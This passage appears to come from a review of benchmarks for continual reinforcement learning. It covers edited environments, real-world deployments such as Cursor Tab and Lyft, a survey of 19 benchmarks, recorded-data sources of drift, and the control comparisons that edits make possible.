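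In a task sequence, the agent faces one task at a time only if all the copies switch tasks together. If they switch at different times, every update mixes data from several tasks, which is close to multi-task training and could make forgetting disappear.

Parallel experience is sometimes realistic, though. A household robot has one body, but an online service may learn from millions of users at the same time, so a benchmark with a single stream of experience would model the service poorly.

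### Environments that nobody reuses

Tang and colleagues complain that many papers build a small environment to demonstrate one problem, and that later work often doesn't reuse it. This makes progress hard to track, because each remedy is tested against a different kind of change. Slippery Ant, one of their examples, has been reused more than most, with several later papers adopting it.

But artificial change can't be the main reason these benchmarks are rarely reused, because Jelly Bean World was rarely reused too. Only two later papers used it. The first introduced PT-DQN, and the second, a tuning study by Mesbahi and colleagues, copied the first one's setup. In both, researchers added scheduled reward swaps to the endless world to get the kind of change they wanted to study.

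### What changes after deployment

How well do edited benchmarks represent the changes that real systems face? Behdin and colleagues describe four kinds of change that can occur after deployment:

- The agent's own actions change its surroundings.
- The surroundings change for other reasons, such as wear or the seasons.
- The people in charge change the goal.
- Situations arise that never came up in training.

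Most of the edits described in earlier sections imitate the second or third kind. Changing friction or gravity imitates wear or a new surface, and swapping rewards imitates a new goal. The other two kinds are harder to produce with a schedule written in advance.

Yet those two matter most in the paper's main examples. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and constantly receives unfamiliar code. Its developers release an updated model and collect new data every 1.5 to 2 hours. After they introduced reinforcement learning, the system made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

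The second example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using a system that keeps learning while it assigns drivers to riders. Every assignment moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft's researchers credit the system with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

These impressive results don't isolate the benefit of never-ending learning. That would require comparing each system with a copy that had stopped learning, and Behdin and colleagues report no such comparison. Some of the gain may have come simply from using reinforcement learning. Cursor Tab's cycle also resembles very frequent retraining, which the paper contrasts with true continual learning when people have to manage the retraining from outside.

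Behdin and colleagues conclude that a deployed agent should keep learning if it still receives a trustworthy reward signal and can't realistically find an optimal policy. They want benchmarks designed around defined features of such problems, in which a larger agent always has more to gain. But to show a fixed policy failing, they also used an artificial change, the growing friction in the Rusting Pendulum. Friction was the obvious choice because they could control it and would know exactly why the fixed policy failed.

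### A review of 19 benchmarks

In October 2026, Meinert and colleagues compared 19 benchmarks and tests with a list of ten properties they consider desirable in a lifelong agent or its evaluation. The first concerns the conditions of the test: no task labels or boundaries, no resets, and learning throughout. Three more concern how the agent is built and how it uses its resources, which scores alone can't show. The review therefore rated the benchmarks on the test conditions and the remaining six properties:

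- keeping old skills while staying able to learn new ones
- remembering for a long time and linking actions to distant results
- learning useful things before any reward depends on them
- predicting the consequences of actions
- weighing risks, delays and competing goals
- coordinating several plans at once

None of the 19 tested all six together in one agent under the required conditions. Jelly Bean World, Forager and AgarCL can run without labels, boundaries or resets, but Meinert and colleagues found that their published experiments provide little evidence about most of the six. For example, Forager's tests show that memory helps, but not that an agent can recall something after a long delay.

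The list is a matter of judgment, and they call it "opinionated" themselves. An agent could be useful without meeting every item. In their view, edited benchmarks are useful in their own right because predefined task sequences allow controlled, repeatable measurements of forgetting and transfer, while continuing worlds show how an agent copes with the lasting results of its own actions. A good overall score in a rich environment doesn't show which abilities produced it, and a bad score is just as hard to explain.

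One proposed benchmark is a grid world based on the design of Jelly Bean World. The agent must eat beans to maintain its food and water levels. A salty bean provides more food than an ordinary one but lowers the agent's water level ten steps later, so the agent should have a water bean ready. Beans don't grow back, which forces the agent to move on. The same kinds of bean have different colors in different regions, so the agent's route determines when the colors change.

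Meinert and colleagues have not yet compared any learning agents in this world. The world may also allow the same shortcut as a small set of tasks, because each color always stands for the same kind of bean and the number of colors is finite. An agent with enough memory could eventually know what every color stands for.

### Change from recorded data

Recorded data contains changes that no benchmark designer invented. Electricity prices, for example, have trends, sudden spikes and periods below zero. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses recorded European prices in HydroDam, a simulation in which the agent makes money by pumping water uphill when power is cheap and releasing it through a turbine when power is expensive. The researchers selected a trained policy using one set of prices, then measured how well it generalized to later prices from the same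 market and to prices from other markets. A lifelong test would require the agent to keep learning as the prices came in.

Internet photographs are another source of real drift. Meinert and colleagues describe CLEAR, a collection of photographs from 2004 to 2014 that shares its name with the replay method. A program learns from them in chronological order, so it has to cope with gradual changes in how things look. But the program only labels photographs and takes no actions, so CLEAR tests continual learning but not reinforcement learning.

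Recorded data also has drawbacks as a source of change. It contains only one sequence of events, so researchers can't repeat an experiment with a different one, and a method may become fitted to the recorded period. They also can't hold one cause constant to see whether it mattered. Finally, the data doesn't change in response to the agent's actions. If an agent buys enough electricity to raise the price in a real market, the recorded price stays the same.

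A model fitted to real data avoids some of these problems. *Towards Affordable Energy* (2026) introduces DR-Gym, in which an electricity company offers customers credits for using less power at certain times. The simulated market switches between calm periods and price spikes, which are linked to temperature. The researchers set the market's parameters using California prices from 2019 and checked it against price statistics from California and Texas. Such a model can generate as many price histories as an experiment needs, but they contain only the patterns its designers built in.

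Tang and colleagues suggest basing the mushroom rewards in Forager on real data, such as temperatures in different cities. This would make the changes less regular and require almost no extra resources. The link between temperature and mushrooms would still be artificial, but the agent could no longer rely on a simple schedule.

### What edits do well

The best argument for editing an environment is that the experimenter can also undo the edit and compare the results, as Dohare and colleagues did when they held friction constant for the walking ant. AgarCL doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because stopping the changes in the cells' sizes would stop the game.

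Knowing exactly when a change happens also lets an experimenter test the agent right then. Sometimes an agent's performance on an old task drops sharply just after a switch and then recovers, which Meinert and colleagues call the stability gap. Tests run only at the end of each task would miss the drop.

Small changes to an environment can isolate one ability. In the LoCA test, researchers change one local fact about an otherwise stable world and check whether the agent can correct the affected predictions without relearning the rest. In another set of tests, built around T-shaped mazes, researchers separately vary how long the agent has to remember something and how long it waits for the result of an action. In a large game, a low score could come from difficulty with either one.

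Edits are therefore well suited to questions like these, as long as the experiment includes the right comparison:

| Question | Edit | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does learning a new task damage an old skill? | Switch between two fixed tasks | An agent that practices only the old task |
| Has the network become worse at learning? | Make many changes of similar difficulty | A fresh network trained on the latest condition |
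| Did the changes cause the decline? | Vary one parameter, such as friction | Equally long training with that parameter constant |
| How quickly does the agent readjust? | Make a sudden change of known size | The same change with shorter and longer intervals |
| Does the method depend on being told? | Keep the sequence but hide the signal | The same method with the signal |

These comparisons require many runs, which are practical in fast simulators such as Forager and MEAL but can take months on one machine in the full version of AgarCL. A researcher using a fast benchmark has time to run the control experiments needed to rule out other explanations.

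Controlled switches are also useful outside simulators. Before Lyft introduced its learning system everywhere, its researchers alternated between the new policy and another one in live service. Demand for rides changes with the hour, the weather and local events, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, the effect of a busy week could have looked like an effect of the new policy. Because the researchers chose when to switch policies, they could measure how much of the difference in results the new one had caused.
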